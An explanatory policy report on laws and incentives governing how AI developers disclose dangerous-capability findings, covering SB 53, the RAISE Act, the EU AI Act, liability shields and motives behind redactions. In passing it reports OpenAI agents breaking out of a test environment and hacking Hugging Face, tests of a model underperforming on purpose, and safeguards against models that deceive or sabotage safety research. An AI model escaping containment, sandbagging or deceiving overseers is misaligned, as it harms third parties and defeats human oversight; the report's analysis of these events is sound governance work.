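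Publication by a government institute has the best record so far. After Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, readers could believe Anthropic's warning about the model without having to trust the company. The institute sells no models and tests those of several companies, so it has little reason to promote Anthropic.

But a government's findings can also be read as serving its policies. In September 2025 the American counterpart of the British institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results proved that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The measurements may well have been accurate, but a reader in Beijing could have drawn the same inference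 about Lutnick's department as Sacks did about Anthropic.

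## Laws that compel disclosure and laws that protect it

If the law requires every large developer to report its dangerous-capability findings, readers have less reason to wonder why a particular developer reported them. California has had such a law since January 2026, and the European Union's has applied since August 2025. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. A different kind of law limits how others can use a report of a problem, which encourages people to come forward. Pilots and hospitals have this protection, but AI developers mostly do not.

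### Who must report what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the law's duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. By the day they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can contain all of this.

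SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

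The public gets much less information about models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the state keeps it confidential. The California Legislature's analysis of late amendments shows that an earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public.

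New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final version to March 27, 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework and follow it, according to Davis Polk (2026). New York differs mainly in having a dedicated regulator, within the state's Department of Financial Services. The department can write further rules and enforce them, so the duties may grow, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

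The EU's AI Act covers any developer that offers its models in the EU. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can meet these requirements. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a full report on each such model, normally before release, and publish a summary only if needed to assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to both companies.

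| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from January 1, 2027 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Public documents | Framework; summary of assessments by release day | Much the same as California | Summaries, where needed |
| Confidential reports | Internal-use summaries, normally every three months | Filings with the Department of Financial Services | Full framework and model report |
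| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Much the same as California | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

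Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's penalties were originally ten times as high. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, and 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

Suppose a developer's tests indicate that its model gives novices substantial help with step X. In California, the developer must publish a summary of the result by release day if the test was part of its framework and concerned a catastrophic risk. It can redact the name of the step to protect the public, but it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A victim's lawyers could request that text in discovery. In Europe, the AI Office would receive the details, but the public might not.

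California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to run uplift trials. A developer reports the assessments it made under its own framework, so one whose framework doesn't include a trial has no trial result to summarise. The law doesn't define "summary" either, and a developer could probably comply without giving any figures. Its definition of a frontier model depends on computing power alone, so a more efficient model with the same dangerous abilities could fall outside the law. The EU's Code is more demanding on testing, since it calls for state-of-the-art evaluations and lists uplift studies as one possible method.

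### Federal override and the White House framework

Congress could replace the state laws, and the Trump administration has encouraged it to. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026). But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

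A bipartisan House draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft from Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models, and impose a duty of care on AI companies. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. A duty of care would make published findings more important in court, since what a company knew about a danger helps determine what care it should have taken.

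Federal testing of AI models before release is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Developers of models above a certain level may then give the government early access for up to 30 days. The White House planned to exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026). It finalised the framework in August but had still not released it on September 10 (CBS News, 2026). Because the framework is secret and the test is classified, the government may learn of a dangerous capability weeks before release, while the public learns only what the developer chooses or is required by state law to publish.

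In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which promises internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

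### False statements and the incentive to say less

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban could cover an interview or a blog post, since it isn't limited to system cards.

Late in the process, legislators added an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so a developer that honestly believed its model couldn't help with a weapon but skipped the obvious test might not qualify. OpenAI's claim that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk from Astra would probably qualify even if an attack later proved it wrong, as long as OpenAI believed the claim and had tested the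 safeguards properly.

Even with this exception, a developer can lower its risk by being vague. A ban on false statements therefore gives a cautious lawyer another reason to replace "Our testers failed to get past the safeguards in 200 hours," which could turn out to be false, with "We take a comprehensive approach to safeguards," which could hardly be false.

Readers debated this problem in the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post explaining the law. One commenter argued that the ban does more good than harm if companies must also discuss catastrophic risk in enough detail. The commenter thought SB 53 probably requires this but wanted to see how the state implements it. Another pointed out that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject.

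The reply is persuasive for the parts of a report that the law requires. A developer that leaves out its assessments breaks the law, and one that summarises only the reassuring results may be making a misleading statement. How well this works depends on how much detail California requires. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the law, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state still has to make.

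The reply doesn't cover voluntary disclosures. SB 53 encourages disclosures beyond its requirements but gives them no additional protection. OpenAI may not have needed to publish its test of whether Astra could underperform on purpose to comply, and publishing it added statements that might be wrong. However, the maximum penalty of $1 million is small compared with what a developer could lose in a shareholder or injury lawsuit, so the ban alone is unlikely to make a large developer drop a section it would otherwise have published.

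### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and said it was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group thought this rating triggered a promise in OpenAI's framework to have safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. According to the group, OpenAI released the model without those safeguards.

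OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the state does not appear to have since announced any penalty under SB 53.

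OpenAI exposed itself to this accusation by rating the model High. If it had chosen a lower rating, nobody could have argued that the safeguards for High models were missing. A law that holds developers to their own frameworks therefore gives them a reason to write vague frameworks and rate their models low. SB 53 partly counteracts this. A developer must publicly justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, and a rating it knows to be too low would be a false statement. But it would be hard to prove that a developer knew its rating was too low when the rating depends on expert judgement.

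California's reporting rules under SB 53 did not cover the most serious incident of the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A California State Assembly analysis lists this among the late amendments, which limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General complained that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. A safety regulator would want to hear about that kind of near miss, but California's law doesn't require developers to report it.

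California can also subpoena developers. The California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that the state was demanding more information as part of a formal investigation of the attack. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by September 30 OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models. The state can obtain much more information through a subpoena than from a required summary, but it issues one only after it has a reason to investigate.

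Duball also relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken company rules. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes a worrying finding to them may have no protection under this law.

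### Whether compulsion changes how people read a report

A report is still an admission even if the law required it. The rule on opposing parties' statements applies whatever the reason for the statement, and companies have no right to refuse to incriminate themselves. The developer can tell the jury that it had to report even a possible danger, which makes the report look less like a confession, but the sentence about step X would still show that the developer knew.

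Some laws address the risk that a disclosure will be used against whoever made it. US rules for medical devices require manufacturers to report injuries that their products may have caused, but state that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused anything. Congress gave stronger protection to road-safety records. Local governments have to identify their most dangerous roads to get certain federal money, and a federal statute keeps the resulting records out of discovery and evidence in lawsuits over accidents. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003) but limited the protection to material that an agency compiled or collected for the programme. A sheriff's accident report, written for ordinary police work, stayed available to victims. SB 53 has neither kind of provision. It exempts confidential reports from public records requests, but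 a plaintiff can still ask the developer for its own copy.

Legal compulsion weakens the inference that a developer publishes because it wants regulation. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have to summarise their risk assessments, readers can't infer anything about a developer's politics from the fact that it did so. They can still draw conclusions from anything a developer adds, but they may find it hard to identify those additions because a system card can mix required and voluntary material. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, so a critic who thinks it wants rules that suit it can describe even its compulsory reports as part of that strategy.

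### The constitutional objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer could argue that SB 53 forces it to express the opinion that AI might cause a catastrophe and that responsible companies plan for one. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

The government's best precedent is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers advertising no-win, no-fee services to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement because it concerned "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the lawyers' own services, was reasonably related to preventing deception, and was not unduly burdensome. A model's virology scores are factual and concern the developer's own product, but whether the model poses a catastrophic risk is a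 judgement on which people strongly disagree.

The Court applied *Zauderer* more narrowly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not cover this notice because it described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is controversial. A developer could argue that AI risk is also controversial, but SB 53 requires it to describe its own product and practices.

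*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to the case of SB 53. A California law made large social media companies tell the state whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with each. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment, because they made companies reveal their views on contested political categories. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce them. SB 53 similarly makes developers write about a category that the state has defined, even if they think the danger is imaginary.

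A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful content, because it made companies judge speech. But it said that requiring a business to measure and report other risks from its services might be acceptable. This distinction helps California, because testing whether a model can help make a pathogen seems closer to measuring a product hazard than to judging speech. SB 53 also lets developers choose their own thresholds and wording. A challenge is therefore most likely to succeed against a future rule that makes a developer adopt the state's conclusion, such as one requiring it to state that its model is catastrophically dangerous.

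### Reports that others cannot use against the reporter

Pilots can report their own mistakes through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names before it shares its findings. If the FAA discovers the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot has had no violation in the past five years. The system has received more than two million reports, but that total doesn't show how many accidents it prevented.

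The choice of NASA matters because the agency cannot punish pilots. California's Office of Emergency Services is also separate from the attorney general, but either office can pass incident reports to other authorities. Removing names would also do little to hide an AI developer's identity. Thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake near the same airport, but anyone who follows AI could guess which of a few companies had described a model with Astra's abilities.

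Hospitals have much stronger protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to an approved patient safety organisation, and the analysis is then privileged in federal and state courts. Patients can still get their medical records, and a hospital can't protect an existing document by sending the organisation a copy. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court ordered a hospital to produce reports of adverse incidents because state law required it to keep them. On that reasoning, a similar federal privilege for AI might not cover the assessments that SB 53 requires.

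The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical information about threats and vulnerabilities, if they first remove unrelated personal information. The law was due to expire after ten years, and it lapsed briefly in 2025 before Congress extended it. The House's draft AI bill would extend it through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). If a model finds an unknown flaw in a browser, the model's developer can probably share the flaw under this law. The law less clearly covers a finding that the model is good at discovering such flaws, and it doesn't cover findings about biological weapons.

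The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs operators of essential services to report major incidents to the government within 72 hours, but keeps those reports out of lawsuits.

| Law or programme | What it shields | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | The reporter's identity; fines and suspensions for inadvertent violations | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, and private lawsuits |
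| Patient safety act (2005) | Analyses prepared for and sent to a patient safety organisation | Medical records, facts, documents kept for other purposes, and malpractice suits |
| Cybersecurity information sharing (2015) | Lawsuits over the act of sharing; public records requests; most regulatory use of what a company shared | Lawsuits over the breach or the poor security itself |
| Critical infrastructure reporting (2022) | The report, and drafts created only to prepare it, in discovery and at trial | Logs, messages and other records that exist for any other reason |

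These laws protect only the report or the act of reporting. An injured person can still use other evidence to sue the organisation for the harm itself.

### Whether openness reduces lawsuits

The best-known evidence that openness can save money comes from the University of Michigan's hospitals. In 2001 they began to investigate errors, tell patients about them, and offer compensation when the hospital was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared claims from 1995 to 2007. After the program began, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The monthly cost of liability fell by about 59%, and the median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95.

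The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years, so the programme can't be credited with the whole decline. The hospitals also employed their own doctors and insured themselves, which made it easier to admit fault and pay quickly. Still, the study is good evidence that telling people about errors doesn't inevitably lead to a surge in lawsuits.

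Apology laws have had less encouraging results. They stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, and are meant to encourage apologies and reduce lawsuits. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, studied claims against about 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty and compared states as they adopted such laws. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, but had no substantial effect for surgeons. This method isolates a law's effect better than Michigan's before-and-after comparison, though the study covers only one specialty.

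The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Michigan's patients got an explanation and, where the hospital was at fault, an offer of money. An apology law only keeps certain statements out of court, and a patient may first learn of an error from the apology. Similarly, if a law made an AI developer's system card inadmissible, victims' lawyers could still read the card, learn which tests to ask about, and look for the same facts in the company's files. Michigan's approach would be hard to copy after a biological attack, because the developer may not know who the victims are and could not afford to compensate them all.

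### Proposals for AI

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, would give AI developers immunity from certain lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products and make a harmful error. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and the instructions that govern the model's behaviour, and keep both up to date. They would lose the immunity for reckless or wilful misconduct. The bill would do little for dangerous-capability findings, because the immunity would apply only when a professional was serving a client, which excludes an attack with a pathogen.

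A California bill of the same year, SB 813, would have let developers seek certification from private bodies approved by the state. In an early version, developers could have used their certification as a defence in injury lawsuits. This would have rewarded them for meeting a standard and not just for publishing, but its effect would have depended heavily on how strict the private bodies were.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) instead ask developers to promise that they won't sue outside researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. This would increase the number of findings that developers don't control, without taking evidence away from victims. It wouldn't help with results that only the developer can produce, such as tests of an unreleased model without safeguards.

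A legislature could also copy the 2022 cybersecurity law and keep reports of dangerous capabilities out of court while leaving test logs and internal messages available as evidence. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of harm, a developer gained from publishing only if a hidden finding had at least an 88% chance of coming out. If this protection cut a publishing developer's payout after a harm from 40 to 20, the required chance would fall to about 63%. The protection would not reduce lost sales or trouble with regulators.

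That improvement would come at victims' expense. In the same example, they receive 20 instead of 40 whenever the developer publishes, even if it would have published without a shield. They may also be unable to prove that a developer knew of a danger and released the model anyway. Florida's experience suggests that the public resents such secrecy. In 2004, its voters gave patients a constitutional right to see hospitals' records of adverse incidents, including many that earlier laws had protected from disclosure.

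A company could also abuse a privilege by routing its most damaging analysis through the protected channel. An AI company could plausibly do this, given the messages in which Meta's lawyers advised researchers to remove findings. A narrow privilege would reduce this risk by covering only reports that a developer sends promptly, and by excluding the underlying data and any case in which the developer knew of a danger and did nothing.

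The US Environmental Protection Agency rewards self-reporting without hiding evidence. Under its audit policy, a company that discovers a violation, reports it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid most or all of the punitive part of the fine. The agency opposes a privilege for environmental audits because it would encourage secrecy. An AI regulator could adopt the same policy for the penalties it controls, but SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, so reducing them would give a developer very little incentive to report a finding that could cost it billions in court.

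## Withholding to prevent misuse, and how to tell motives apart

Developers would withhold parts of some dangerous-capability findings even if they faced no risk of lawsuits or fines. Naming a particular step in a dangerous process could help an attacker, and test questions become less useful once models can train on them. Other details would help rivals or breach a contract, and staff may not have time to write a careful report before a release. A developer whose real concern is lawsuits or bad press can also cite any of these reasons. Readers can sometimes infer the motive from what the developer removed, what it left in, and whom it allowed to see the removed material.

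### Reasons unrelated to blame

An attacker gains little from reading that a model can help make a pathogen, but a report that named the exact step it helped with, and the wording that got past its safeguards, would be much closer to a set of instructions. How long a developer should withhold such details depends on how long they stay dangerous. A software flaw can be safely described once users have installed the fix, but a method for making a pathogen can stay dangerous for decades.

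Publishing test questions can spoil a test, because a later model that has trained on the answers can score well without having the skill. This can happen with private tests too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's own evaluations leaked into its training data. A developer can keep its questions secret and still publish the scores, the number of questions and how it ran the test, so protecting the test doesn't justify withholding those details.

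US law protects a trade secret only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that publishes its training methods in a system card loses that protection for them. A developer may also have promised a customer or supplier not to disclose something, and export controls can forbid publication.

The most ordinary reason is lack of time, which Anthropic has given. Before publishing its August 2026 risk report, the company gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and Slack messages and asked whether the draft left out or over-redacted anything. The model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called its criticisms fair, said that with more time it would have been worth addressing some of them in more detail, and published anyway. Lack of time would be a stronger excuse for a system card, which has to be ready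 for a launch, than for a risk report, whose date Anthropic chooses within a window of three to six months.

### Who sees the full text

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives four reasons for redacting a risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity is not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive, and intellectual property includes "other confidential business information", which could cover a great deal. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, but warns that many justifications will be very general.

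| Reader | What Anthropic's policy promises |
|---|---|
| The public | A redacted version that discloses each redaction |
| All staff with regular clearance | A version with minimal redactions |
| At least 200 employees | The full report |
| Outside reviewers, in a full external review | The full report, apart from anything Anthropic must redact for legal reasons |

Anthropic must get a full external review only if the report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so heavy that a reader of the public version couldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's leaders largely decide whether these conditions are met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but The Next Web reported that it had not done so when the August report came out.

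Anthropic has invited more review than its policy requires. METR has read unredacted drafts since it reviewed a pilot report in 2025. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that the public version lacks. METR has also been free to disagree. In May, METR (2026) wrote of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

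The terms of these reviews matter as much as the results. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. Published reviews can't show how often a company uses a veto, though, because vetoed reviews aren't published. For its later work, METR obtained the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's, and that the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators.

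Counting redactions is a poor way to measure secrecy, because evidence left out of the first draft never has to be redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to assess in the February report, although METR used non-public evidence to judge the report.

Governments are the obvious recipients of details too dangerous to publish. Anthropic promises in its policy that, if its models can replace rare weapons specialists, it will identify the most worrying routes to an attack and share them with policymakers. A Foreign Office minister confirmed in a written answer on December 3, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release. The minister did not say what developers tell the institute in confidence.

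This cooperation has had gaps. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. Fear of misuse does not explain the refusal well, because a government institute can keep dangerous details secret. A tight schedule, worry about leaks to rivals, or a wish to deal only with Washington would each explain it better.

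### What each motive predicts

If a developer withholds a finding for one reason alone, the missing material should follow a pattern.

| Motive | What the developer removes | What it leaves in | Confidential copies | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Dangerous steps and ways past the safeguards | Conclusions and most scores | Yes, especially for governments | It publishes once the danger has passed |
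| Protecting a test | Questions and answers | Scores and a description of the method | Yes, for other testers | It publishes when it retires the test |
| Fear of lawsuits | Conclusions and written judgements | Neutral descriptions | Few, since plaintiffs can demand them | It stays silent while a lawsuit is possible |
| Competition | Figures on speed, computing power and training | Conclusions about risk | Yes, under strict secrecy | It publishes once rivals know as much |
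| Lack of time | Whole sections, reassuring ones included | Whatever was ready | Drafts | It publishes in full after a delay |
| Politics | Alarming language | Scores in the technical pages | Depends on who is asking | It waits for a quieter moment |

Concerns about misuse and competition both lead developers to remove technical methods from what they publish and show them to a trusted outsider. Details that matter to only one audience help distinguish the two motives. For example, the amount of computing power used in a training run is useful to a rival but of little use to a poisoner, so withholding it suggests a concern about competition.

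Fear of lawsuits and fear of politicians both lead a company to soften its published conclusions, but only fear of lawsuits gives it much reason to keep a judgement out of its private files too. Lack of time and politics both delay publication, but a team that is only busy will be late with good news as often as with bad, and will publish eventually. Lack of time could explain why OpenAI's system card for deep research was late, but it can't fully explain why GPT-4.1 never got one.

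A developer can also have several motives for shortening a report. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published in May, is a shortened account of the company's bioweapons safeguards. It keeps the conclusion that they met the company's standard, and says that the internal version has more detail on proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses. These categories correspond to competition, misuse and lack of time, but readers can't tell from such a general note which motive explains a particular gap.

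### Applying the predictions

#### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

The clearest case of a competitive motive is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR concluded that the company's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

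The published version kept an alarming conclusion but left out the figures behind it, which a trusted outsider saw in confidence. This is what we would expect if the motive were competition. A company that mainly feared lawsuits or regulators would have fought hardest over the conclusion, because plaintiffs and regulators would quote it.

The stated reason still fits two motives. A company that wants to protect its lead and a company that sincerely fears a faster race would both hide whatever helps rivals speed up. Readers can't tell from the redactions which motive Anthropic has, and it may well have both.

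Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic on November 27 for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

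If competition is Anthropic's only motive, it should be willing to show the committee the report under strict conditions. A second refusal would make a political motive more plausible but wouldn't prove it, because Anthropic could also be worried about a leak. Members of Parliament can't be sued for what they say in the chamber, so Anthropic would have less protection than it has with METR, which can sign a contract.

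#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Competition explains the wording of the August risk report less well. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

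The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A rival might learn something from the estimate, but very little from the admission that the true figure might be above two. Both details were public by November 10, although Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's work. So either the details lost their commercial value within three months, or Anthropic had left them out for some other reason. It may have worried about how officials or investors would react to a model on the edge of a threshold. Someone may also have shortened an uncertain passage, and the result would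 look the same.

#### The contractors and the missing incident

The same risk report includes a disclosure that a company driven mainly by fear of lawsuits would be unlikely to make. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that from May 2025 until April 2026, its filters against bioweapons requests did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The fault also turned off the logging of suspicious requests. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

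The company later had a model search the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic then raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", in effect admitting in writing that its earlier report was wrong.

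Anthropic described the gap only after closing it, as would be expected if it was concerned about misuse. The company also says it disclosed such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. Fear of lawsuits would give a developer a reason to stay silent, but not a very strong one in this case, because there is no known victim who could sue.

Yet the public version of the report omits another incident entirely. According to Mythos 5's review of the draft, this incident was among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models are aligned, and the company could have published an abstract version. If that is right, Anthropic did not need to remove all of it to prevent misuse or protect its competitive position, since withholding for either reason should still leave the conclusion in the report. A lawyer or a contract with another company might have required the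 omission. The Next Web reports that Anthropic cited lack of time in response to the review's first two criticisms, but does not report that explanation for this one.

#### OpenAI and METR

There is less evidence about other developers. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had redacted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist", and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

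Competition could explain the missing reasoning, because rivals can use it to train their own models. The checklist is more ambiguous, because a lawyer and a company that wanted to keep its internal procedures private would both care about the exact wording of any assurance OpenAI had given in writing. Since METR's conclusions remained intact, fear of lawsuits had at most a small effect.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might be misaligned. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it says otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Meta took part even though it had published little about the dangers of Llama 4 the year before. A company that wanted above all to avoid creating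 evidence would not invite outsiders to inspect its models and write down what they found. Meta may object less to testing than to publishing, or it may have changed its mind.

### What people inside the companies have said

Direct evidence about motives comes mostly from the companies. White's letter is the most useful example because it gives a reason for particular redactions and acknowledges their drawbacks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, gave the same reason on X, according to Brinsa. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

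These statements deserve some weight because a false explanation would be risky. At least 200 employees are supposed to see each full risk report, and Anthropic says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. But companies are unlikely to announce that they cut a passage because a jury might read it, so the lack of such announcements is almost no evidence that companies never do this.

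Former employees have said more about politics and image than about lawsuits. The OpenAI researchers who complained of pressure on their publications were talking about economics and policy, and none of them described a hidden test of a dangerous capability. In a rare disclosure of an internal argument, Mythos 5's review said that the decision to raise Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It did not say what anyone feared would happen if the higher rating came out.

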